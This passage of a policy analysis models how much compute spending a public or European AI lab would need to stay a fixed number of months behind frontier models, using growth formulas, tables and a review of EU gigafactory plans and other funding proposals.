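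The general result follows from the compute share, (g · c)^(−L). If L, g and c stay the same, so does the share, and the follower's run is a fixed fraction of a frontier run that gets g times larger every year. Meanwhile each dollar buys h times as much computation, so

yearly growth in required compute = g

yearly growth in required spending = g / h

With g = 5 and h = 1.49, spending on the final run has to grow 3.4-fold a year. If the R&D multiplier stays the same, the whole compute budget grows at that rate too. To stay six months behind, a lab that spends $3.3 billion on compute this year would need about $11 billion next year.

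The leaders' own spending has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. These rates should be close to g/h, because a frontier run that gets g times larger while computation gets h times cheaper costs g/h times as much. A follower with a constant share pays a constant fraction of that cost, so it has to raise its spending as fast as the leaders do. Its budget shrinks only if g falls below h, when the leaders also spend less on each year's run than on the last.

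Neither c nor L affects this growth rate. For a lab twelve months behind, the final run costs $0.11 billion at c = 3 and $0.02 billion at c = 16. A year later, the final run at the same lag costs $0.36 billion at c = 3 and $0.07 billion at c = 16. Better methods make the run much cheaper in both years, but its cost still rises 3.4-fold. Accepting a longer lag also lowers the cost without slowing its growth.

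Efficiency could offset the growth only if c itself kept rising. To keep the budget flat, c would have to grow each year by a factor of

(g / h)^(1/L)

For a lab twelve months behind, c would have to rise 3.4-fold every year, from 3 to 10, then 34, then 113. For a lab six months behind, it would have to rise 11-fold every year, reaching about 380 after two years. The highest published estimate of c is 60.

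### How falling costs are misread

The cost of matching one particular model, as Lab A does, falls by a factor of c · h a year, or about 4.5 at c = 3. The cost of keeping up with the frontier is a different quantity, though the two are easy to confuse.

Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), projects that the cost of training a model of any given capability falls about 1,000-fold within five years. That is a factor of 4 a year. The same study reports that the cost of training the largest models was doubling about every ten months, or growing 64-fold in five years. Suppose that both trends continue and that a frontier run costs $100 million in year 0:

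| Training run | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model of the day | $100 million | $6.4 billion |
| Match the frontier model of year 0 | $100 million | $0.1 million |
| Stay one year behind | $11 million | $700 million |

A lab that stays one year behind the frontier would cost 64 times as much in year 5 as in year 0. A funder who read only about the 1,000-fold fall might expect it to cost almost nothing by then.

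Scharre expects rising costs to limit the frontier to a few companies while older capabilities spread quickly. Scharre also assumes that cost growth will slow as training runs approach the limit of what private companies can spend, so the $6.4 billion figure extrapolates the trend and is not Scharre's forecast.

Scharre also considers developers who can't buy better chips because of export controls. For them h is 1, so at g = 5 their budget has to grow fivefold each year to keep the lag constant, instead of 3.4-fold. Scharre expects them to be priced out of the frontier quickly but still able to train models two to three years behind it.

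Better methods do not necessarily bring followers closer to the leaders. In the basic model of Pilz and colleagues, every developer keeps its spending constant and benefits equally from better chips and methods (the case g = h). A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would stay about 18 months behind at c = 3, however long the improvements continued. Epoch AI similarly argues that if compute-poor companies and their richer rivals benefit equally from a new technique, a tenfold compute gap between them remains tenfold.

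### What happens on a flat budget

With the same amount of money every year, a lab can buy h times as much compute each year while the frontier run grows by a factor of g. Its compute share therefore shrinks by a factor of g/h a year. Since L = ln(1/share) / ln(g · c), the lag grows every year by

(ln g − ln h) / (ln g + ln c) years

At g = 5 and h = 1.49, the lag grows by 5.4 months a year if c is 3 and by 3.3 months a year if c is 16. After two years, a lab that starts six months behind would be about 17 months behind if c is 3 and almost 13 months behind if c is 16.

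The growing lag is easy to miss because, at the slow rate, the lab still makes about 6.6 months of frontier progress each year.

A lab that buys a cluster once and never upgrades it, perhaps with a one-off grant, does worse. Its yearly compute stays the same, so h drops out of the formula and the lag grows by about 7 months a year at the slow rate and 4.4 at the fast one. The table shows the months added to the lag each year, including for budgets that grow by less than a constant lag requires.

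| Lab's spending | c = 3 | c = 8 | c = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, never upgraded | 7.1 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Same budget every year | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Budget grows 10% a year | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Budget doubles every year | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Budget grows 3.4-fold a year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A budget increase of 10% a year would be generous for most public bodies, but at the slow rate it reduces the growth in the lag by less than half a month a year. Even a lab whose budget doubles every year falls further behind.

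A larger starting budget doesn't help for long either. If a lab doubles its budget once and then keeps it flat, it gains two to three months on the frontier. It loses them within seven months, whatever the value of c, because that is how long the required spending takes to double.

### If frontier growth slows down

The table shows what different frontier growth rates would mean for a follower, with h = 1.49, c = 3 and no knowledge delay.

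| Frontier growth rate | Yearly growth in spending for a constant lag | Share needed for twelve months behind | Yearly change in lag on a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (trend since 2020) | 3.4 times | 6.7% | 5.4 months longer |
| 4 (central value) | 2.7 times | 8.3% | 4.8 months longer |
| 2.5 (growth in new chip capacity) | 1.7 times | 13% | 3.1 months longer |
| 1.49 (equal to h) | No growth | 22% | No change |
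| 1 (frontier runs stop growing) | Falls by a third | 33% | 4.4 months shorter |

Because the share rises, a slowdown makes the lab look more expensive relative to the leaders, although its costs grow more slowly.

The follower also benefits late. Suppose frontier growth drops today from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year. For the next year, a lab twelve months behind still has to match models built during the fivefold growth. Its run grows from 6.7 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP and its spending rises 3.4-fold, just as they would have without the slowdown. The frontier run grows only from 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, so the lab's run doubles to 13% of the frontier run's size. The lab's spending growth doesn't drop to 1.7-fold until the second year. In general, a change in frontier growth takes L years to affect the costs of a follower L years behind.

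The delay is useful for planning, because the leaders have already released the model that a lab twelve months behind must match next year. The lab can estimate that model's training compute now, and only has to forecast how much less compute it will need to reproduce the model by then.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is plausible within a few years, once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. A fall to 1.49-fold would take longer, because Epoch AI points out that the world's stock of computing power would keep growing for years even if investment in chips stopped rising. Suppose nobody retires old chips, and yearly additions to the stock, which had been growing 2.5-fold a year, start growing only as fast as chips get cheaper. The stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. If frontier runs grew at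 the same rate as the stock, the spending needed for a constant lag would eventually rise by only 27%, then 14%, then 8% a year.

A change in h can matter as much as a change in g. For a lab that rented H100s, h was only about 0.62 in the year to October 2026 because rents rose. At g = 5, the lab would have needed eight times as much money to keep its lag constant that year.

### AI that speeds up its makers' research

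These results assume that g and c are steady, but AI may already be changing the pace of research. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building their successors.

It isn't clear how much this speeds up progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI now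 does work that would otherwise have required more researchers or compute, but they give a follower little basis for changing its forecast.

An outside investigation hasn't settled the question either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that it expects to keep some of the gains to itself, at least for a while.

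The effect on a follower depends on how long that while is. If the leaders' methods improve by a factor of a each year, then

yearly growth in required spending = (g / h) · (a / yearly improvement in the follower's methods)

If every new method reaches the follower after a fixed delay, the follower's methods improve as fast as the leaders'. The last factor is then 1, so spending still has to grow by g/h. Faster research would lower the compute share needed for a given lag once the new pace had lasted longer than the lag. For a lab six months behind with a three-month knowledge delay and g = 5, the share would fall from 34% to 26% if efficiency improved ninefold a year instead of threefold.

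The follower fares much worse if the leaders' private advantage keeps growing. Suppose the leaders' methods improve sixfold a year and the follower's only threefold. The compute needed for a constant lag then grows tenfold a year, and spending has to grow 6.7-fold a year. The follower's knowledge delay would lengthen by almost five months a year. So far, other labs have reproduced important methods within months, which fits a fixed delay better than a growing one.

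A follower can also use AI in its research, but its models are L years behind the leaders' and it has fewer chips to run them on. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the leaders' gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. It expected that to change within a few years, and warned that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. A lab should therefore check every year whether its methods are improving as fast as the leaders', because a growing knowledge delay would raise its costs before any change appeared in frontier compute.

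### Agreed limits on capability

An agreement to hold the frontier at some level would give the follower a fixed target. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) becomes relative to people. They would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

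Suppose such a limit stopped the frontier at today's level for two years. At c = 3, a lab twelve months behind spends $0.11 billion on its final run now. Next year it has to match today's frontier, so the cost rises to $0.36 billion, as it would have without the limit. The year after that, the target is the same and the cost falls to $0.08 billion. If the lab instead kept spending $0.11 billion a year, it would catch up with the leaders after about 22 months.

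A temporary limit might only postpone the expense. The leaders could keep buying chips and improving their methods during the two years, then train the model they would have had by that date anyway. A year later, the follower would need a training run costing about $4 billion to match that model. That is the same cost as without the limit, but the whole increase from $0.08 billion would come in a single year. A public lab would find a 50-fold increase much harder to fund than steady growth. It could prepare by saving the money it didn't need during the pause.

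A limit also has to cover whatever makes models more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures but objects that loss misses everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. If a limit applied only to loss, the leaders could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, and the follower would still have to keep up.

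In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's article, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh on a first proposal, but OpenAI does describe the limits as "evolving", which leaves room for the frontier to keep moving. A lab shouldn't lower its budget until the leaders have agreed on a particular limit and outsiders can check that they are keeping to it.

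### Diminishing returns to compute

A growing lag would matter less if the difference between old and new models eventually became too small to notice. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen. They compare frontier models with a "meek" model that someone trains on a constant budget of $1,000, and assume that loss depends on effective compute in this way:

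loss = 1070 · (effective compute)^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7, so returns diminish as a model approaches that floor. Both developers benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The frontier developer also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows 3.9-fold.

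The difference in loss rises at first because the frontier developer moves ahead quickly, then shrinks as both models approach the same minimum loss. It peaks after a little over three years with these values, but only after about ten with an older scaling law.

The same assumptions also give the lag in time, which never stops growing:

| Years since both had the same budget | Difference in loss | Lag of the constant-budget model |
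|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

After twenty years the meek model predicts text almost as well as the frontier model, but it is nearly ten years behind. Diminishing returns therefore don't reduce the compute needed to stay a fixed number of months behind. If small differences in loss correspond to small differences in usefulness, diminishing returns are a reason to accept a longer lag.

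Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their argument, which relies on models learning to imitate a fixed body of human text, applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or on AI-generated data. They also note that a small difference in loss can hide a difference in an important skill such as arithmetic, which affects only a small part of all text. Their evidence from released models is mixed. On one benchmark, the best of the models that are cheap to run have come much closer to the best overall. But when the researchers used model size as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call those data inconclusive.

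A year later, the three researchers revised their position with two co-authors in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that the gap closes in the long run on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test. On a measure without a maximum, the gap generally closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by only about 0.7 between 10^13 and 10^26 FLOP. Most of the unbounded measures they examine rise faster than that, so the gap persists on them.

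The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and one model gets 99% of steps right while another gets 99.5%. The first model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has the same chance of completing one of about 138. If both models halve their error rates, the difference in accuracy on single steps shrinks from half a percentage point to a quarter, but the difference in task length doubles. METR's measure of task length has no maximum, so a lab on a flat budget should expect to fall further behind on it.

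The gap also keeps growing on capability scales that rise with the logarithm of compute. The frontier gains about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a lab with a flat budget falls 5.4 months further behind each year, its gap widens by about 6 points annually.

Fogelson and colleagues note that even where the gap eventually closes, it first has to widen, possibly for a long time. A lab that opens now could see the gap widen for its first several years.

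A growing lag does little harm on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as content filtering, or chess against human players, where a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion. It does more harm in cyber defence, because the defender's model has to cope with whatever model the attacker uses. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about trading and lawsuits, where a slight advantage over an opponent can decide the outcome.

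Diminishing returns could also lower the follower's costs indirectly, by making the leaders less willing to pay for larger runs. Fogelson and colleagues argue that exponential growth in compute can continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. If customers mostly need tasks that cheaper models already do well, the leaders have little reason to keep raising their spending, and g could fall towards h. But g can stay well above h as long as customers keep paying more for models that complete longer and harder tasks and the supply of chips allows it.

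## Planning a public lab's budget over several years

If the trend since 2020 continues, a parliament that approves a lab's first-year compute budget has approved about 2% of what four years will cost. Spending for a constant lag grows each year by a factor of x = g/h, so

four-year total = first-year budget × (1 + x + x² + x³)

With g = 5 and h = 1.49, x is 3.36 and the total budget is 53 times the first year's. The table shows the compute budgets in billions of dollars, starting from a frontier run of 10^27 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, with c = 3 and an R&D multiplier of 8.

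| Year | 12 months behind | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 11 | 22 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 37 | 73 |
| 4 | 32 | 125 | 246 |
| Total | 46 | 176 | 347 |

The fourth year accounts for 71% of each total and is also the least reliable estimate. By then a frontier run would cost about $61 billion. A leader with OpenAI's 2024 multiplier of about 10 would be spending over $600 billion a year on research compute, nearly as much as the capital spending of all the largest cloud companies in 2026. Frontier growth will probably slow before that happens. The next table shows how the four-year totals change under other assumptions, in billions of dollars.

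| Assumptions | 12 months behind | 6 months behind | 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 5, c = 3 | 46 | 176 | 347 |
| g = 5, c = 16 | 9 | 76 | 229 |
| g = 4, c = 8 (central values) | 12 | 68 | 163 |
| g falls to 2.5 today, c = 3 | 17 | 46 | 78 |
| g falls to 2.5 today, c = 16 | 3 | 20 | 51 |

A lab twelve months behind should therefore focus its forecasting mainly on c, and a lab three months behind should focus mainly on g.

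Small errors in the growth rate compound quickly. Epoch AI's range for g is 4 to 6, which means 16 to 36 times the compute after two years. A lab six months behind that spends $3.3 billion in its first year would need $24 billion in its third year if g is 4 and $54 billion if g is 6. If it planned for fourfold annual growth and the frontier grew sixfold, it would be about three and a half months further behind by then, at c = 3. Changes in chip prices compound in the same way. If computation stopped getting cheaper (h = 1), four years would cost 156 times as much as the first year instead of 53 times.

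### Lead times

A lab that wants its own data centre has to choose its size long before it knows what the frontier will look like. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that 18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark for a big data centre. The training run comes after that. Suppose pre-training takes three months, and post-training, testing and release take another three. If the lab orders its data centre 24 months before training starts, its schedule looks like this:

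| Lag | Training starts | Time from order to the target's release | Compute needed if g is 6, relative to g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months after the target's release | 18 months | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | On the day of the target's release | 24 months | 2.25 times |
| 3 months | 3 months before the target's release | 27 months | 2.5 times |

A lab three months behind has to start training before the model it wants to match is public. It can't test that model or learn from its outputs until its own pre-training is over, so it has to choose the size of its run from a forecast. A lab twelve months behind can study the model it wants to match for half a year before it starts training.

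Renting compute shortens the wait but is expensive at short notice. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. One month's rent is more than the first-year compute budget of a lab twelve months behind.

Government procedures take time too. The European Union originally wanted bids for its new AI data centres by 12 November 2026. It has since moved the deadline for the medium-sized ones to 4 February 2027 so that member states can finish their budget procedures, according to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier training compute will grow by about 45% in those twelve weeks.

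### What Europe has committed

These data centres, which the EU calls AI gigafactories, are the largest public programme that a European lab could hope to use. News reports usually describe them as having over 100,000 chips each. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, gives that as the minimum for every site. The official text, EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), asks for less. It measures chips in H100 equivalents and sets two sizes:

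| | Medium (4 sites) | Large (3 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site at opening | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

For comparison, JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful machine in Europe's existing network of AI factories, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents. Bidders can build more than the minimum but get no extra EU money for it.

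National governments have to at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to about €10 billion, or $11.4 billion at the exchange rate in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). That would cover almost the whole cost of staying twelve months behind the frontier for four years on the central values, and a quarter of the cost on the cautious ones. But most of this money isn't certain. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, and the other €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

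Governments also promise only to buy computing time once a site works, so the companies running it have to raise the money to build it, which will be at least €4–5 billion per site. The EU's part can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing hardware. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). France plans to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*.

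No site had been chosen as of late 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the EU had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often submit such bids at the last moment. The December deadline has now passed for the large sites.

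Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) describes a bid by Nokia, Telia and three other companies to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. According to Lockwood, a French group called AION eventually wants the equivalent of 288,000 H100s, almost three times the minimum for a large site.

The winners of the AI gigafactories call should be selected in early 2027 and start operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The first sites would therefore open in about the second half of 2028.

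### The lag one site could sustain

Suppose, generously, that a public lab had a whole site to itself. At 35% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.1 × 10^22 operations a year. With a multiplier of 8, the final run uses an eighth of the site's yearly output. The table compares that run with today's illustrative frontier run of 10^27 FLOP and with one 25 times larger in late 2028. In each range, the shorter lag assumes c = 16 and the longer lag assumes c = 3. Both assume g = 5 and no knowledge delay.

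| Site | Final run | Lag behind today's frontier | Lag in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 9 to 15 months | 18 to 29 months |
| Large gigafactory at opening | 5.5 × 10^25 | 8 to 13 | 17 to 27 |
| Large gigafactory after expansion | 1.4 × 10^26 | 5 to 9 | 14 to 23 |
| AION's eventual goal | 3.9 × 10^26 | 3 to 4 | 11 to 18 |
| All seven gigafactories at opening | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3 to 5 | 12 to 20 |

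A site with 100,000 chips that opened today could keep a lab within twelve months of the frontier for about five months if c = 3, or a year and a half if c = 16. On this trend, it couldn't do so at all in late 2028. Expanding a large site from 40,000 to 100,000 chips offsets only seven months of frontier growth, whatever c is.

A public lab would get much less than a whole site. In the first phase, the EU and national governments would together buy at least €400 million of computing time at a large site. Over five years, the example term in the tender, that minimum is about $91 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, this would be enough to run 5,200 H100s continuously, or 13% of the site. A lab that had all of this time would be 13 to 22 months behind today's frontier, but a public lab would have to share it with researchers, small companies and public administrations.

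The contract terms also make it hard to plan a large run. Operators are required to provide a single undivided block of chips for training large models only on a "best-efforts basis", around the work of their commercial customers, so a lab three months behind the frontier can't count on having one when its schedule calls for it.

The EU didn't design the gigafactories to supply a single lab, so none of this makes them a failure. Between 40% and 50% of the computing time that governments initially buy is for ready-made AI services, which are more useful to an office that wants to use a model than to a team that wants to train one. A government that wants to keep a lab a fixed number of months behind the frontier has to pay for chips that the lab controls.

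### A shared model one or two steps behind

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's proposed shared model comes closest to the kind of lab this calculation describes. They want its weights to be open, partly to hold down the leaders' prices. As evidence that open models do this, they note that MiniMax M2.5 costs $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25.

They call the project "probably affordable" but don't say how many months a tier is. If a tier is six months, staying one tier behind would cost $176 billion over four years on the cautious assumptions and $68 billion on the central ones. Staying two tiers behind would cost $46 billion on the cautious assumptions and $12 billion on the central ones. They also quote an older Epoch AI estimate that the cost of frontier training has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If growth returned to that slower rate, the cautious totals would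 fall to $76 billion for one tier and $20 billion for two.

The claim holds up reasonably well over four years for a twelve-month lag, but only for the first year or two for a six-month lag. After that, the cost of staying six months behind depends on whether the frontier slows down. Their own argument also favours the longer lag, because they think moving from a six-month-old model to the newest one adds little value for most organisations, which are held back by their workflows and rules. If so, a coalition shouldn't pay four or five times as much to be six months closer.

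One reader objected that if competition already makes models cheap, Europe should use them rather than spend large sums to compete. Garicano and Saa-Requejo answer that the shared model is an option in case competition fails. That is a reasonable argument for insurance, but it has to be weighed against an annual cost that more than doubles every year under most of these assumptions.

### Paying for the frontier itself

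Leicht argues that if access to the best models really is at risk, only a frontier model of one's own will do. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht guesses that a coalition of countries would need about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Compensation and subsidies to hold off political opposition | 80 |
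| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Temporary compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

The items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Leicht admits to not being a chip expert and claims only that the total is the right order of magnitude.

If each chip is worth 2.3 H100s, the project would end up with the equivalent of 6.9 million H100s, and an eighth of their yearly output would allow a training run of 9.4 × 10^27 FLOP. After three years of fourfold annual growth, the frontier run would be 6.4 × 10^28 FLOP. With c = 8, the formula then puts the project more than six months behind. If frontier growth fell to 2.5-fold a year today, the project would be two months behind. So $500 billion looks like enough for parity only if frontier growth slows.

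Leicht sized the project to match the data centres that one American lab has already scheduled, and expects American labs to add more. If they don't, their training runs can't stay on the old trend for four years either, which would make Leicht's figure much more plausible.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be scarcer, American labs further ahead and American retaliation more likely. The frontier's growth alone could add that much. At the central growth rate, a six-month wait multiplies the cost of a given position by 1.6, which adds about $190 billion to a $300 billion compute bill. At g = 2.5, it adds about $90 billion.

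Followers could also face high staff costs. Leicht expects about 3,000 technical staff to cost $40 billion over four years, or $3.3 million a person each year, because their pay must make up for the lack of shares. That is ten times the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues found typical. If a follower had to pay 1,000 people $3.3 million each, its annual wage bill would equal the first-year compute budget of a lab six months behind.

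### Whether a steady follower makes sense

Leicht doubts that a follower could stay four months behind for long, or that doing so would be worth much. One of Leicht's objections is that a lab that does everything independently and is merely four months slower would spend almost as much as a leader and have nothing special to sell. But with g = 5 and c = 3, staying four months behind takes 41% of the frontier's compute, and the central values give 32%. Even a lab that got no new methods during those four months would need only about 60%. Still, 41% means $277 billion over four years, so Leicht is right that coming second this way would be very expensive.

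The political objection is that the United States would dislike it. If the follower published its weights, every dangerous capability would be available to everyone four months after it first appeared, and American companies would have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut them. A coalition could avoid most of this by keeping its model closed, but then the model would no longer restrain prices in the way Garicano and Saa-Requejo want.

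Leicht also poses a dilemma. If the United States restricts access to its best models, a follower can no longer see or learn from the frontier, and being second is worth little. If it doesn't, countries can just import the models.

Access to frontier models can change suddenly. *The Moonshot* opens with the American government using export controls to force the shutdown of Claude Fable 5. On the day of such a shutdown, a country with a model six months behind the frontier is much better off than one with nothing. This protection weakens the longer the restriction lasts, and is poor if the restriction is permanent, because a lab cut off from new methods and outputs needs roughly twice the compute to stay six months behind.

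### Pooling and buying access

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), a group of 29 researchers and policy specialists, think that countries outside the United States and China could reach the frontier together without matching American spending. Their paper, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that these countries pool compute, staff and expensive expert data, then make a few bets on promising research that doesn't depend on matching the leaders' scale.

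Abecassis and colleagues expected a leading training run to cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The first figure is close to the $1.6 billion for the illustrative run here. The second is based on costs growing 2.4-fold a year, whereas the central values would give about $12 billion. They note that these figures cover single runs. A full research programme would cost several times more.

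The plan for compute is out of date. It relied on five gigafactories, each with over 100,000 chips, by 2027. Even if all five had opened on time and worked for a single lab, that lab would have been five to nine months behind the frontier in late 2027. To close that gap through better research alone, the lab would have had to develop methods about seven times as efficient as the leaders' and maintain that advantage. Research might produce such an advantage, but a finance ministry can't budget on the assumption that it will.

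Pooling is the stronger half of the proposal. The cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many countries use it, so ten countries that split the cost of staying twelve months behind the frontier equally would each pay $4.6 billion over four years under the cautious assumptions, instead of $46 billion each for separate labs. Abecassis and colleagues also point out that a partnership that misses the frontier would still have trained staff, built data sets and improved infrastructure. Leicht, however, thinks a half-funded attempt isn't worth making.

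For now, Leicht prefers buying access. Under a "compute-for-access" deal, a country helps an American lab quickly build a large data centre, perhaps a gigawatt within two years. In return, the lab promises to offer the same models in that country as in America. At Leicht's prices, a gigawatt costs around $50 billion, slightly more than the cost of staying twelve months behind for four years, but the companies would pay for it. A gigawatt of recent Nvidia chips provides roughly as much compute as 1.2 million H100s, twice the minimum for all seven gigafactories after expansion.

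This is by far the cheapest choice for taxpayers, and it gives users the newest model, but the country owns nothing. A promise of equal treatment gives no protection when the United States withdraws a model from its own market too, as it did with Fable 5. Leicht hopes that labs with contracts abroad would lobby Washington against restrictions, but no existing deal guarantees equal treatment.

### Rules for the budget

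A government that still wants its own lab has to decide what happens when the frontier moves faster or slower than planned. It could index the budget to frontier compute:

next year's budget = this year's budget × (compute of next year's target ÷ compute of this year's target) ÷ h

This rule suits a lab twelve months behind, because next year's target is already on the market. Suppose the lab expected the new target to have taken five times as much compute as the old one, but it took only three times as much according to the best estimates. The lab's budget then rises from $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion instead of $2.9 billion. Data centres take two years to build, so the government should commit money for two years and let the index set the rest. The rule stops working when outsiders can no longer tell how much compute the leaders use. An early sign is that credible estimates for the same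 model differ by more than a factor of 5, which is a year of growth.

Another rule lets the lag vary within a range, such as six to twelve months. A lab could start six months behind, keep its budget flat for a second year while it drifts towards twelve months, and then raise its spending only enough to stay there. With c = 3 and g = 5, this costs about $48 billion over four years, compared with $176 billion for staying six months behind throughout and $46 billion for staying twelve months behind throughout.

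The lab crosses the band in about 13 months, much less time than anyone needs to build a data centre. It therefore has to order the next expansion, or sign a contract to rent one, while its lag is still near six months. If the lag passes nine months and the lab hasn't signed for that compute, it is already on course to fall out of the band.

A government could also set a capability floor, such as today's frontier model, instead of a fixed lag. The lab would then have a fixed target, as Lab A does, until a particular need justified raising the floor. With c = 3, reproducing today's frontier model a year from now would take a compute budget of about $2.9 billion, and waiting another year would reduce that to about $0.6 billion. A fixed floor works well for translation or document processing, but for cyber defence the government would have to keep raising it. The first sign that the floor was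 too low would be ministries buying access to foreign models for tasks that the public model was supposed to handle.

Starting from open weights costs the least of the four options. The lab should track the age of the best open-weight model, which was one month in early December 2026. If that age reached six months, or if the leading open developers began to keep their best models closed, the lab would need to start pre-training its own. It should already have the staff and an option on the chips by then, because the wait for a data centre can be as long as two years.
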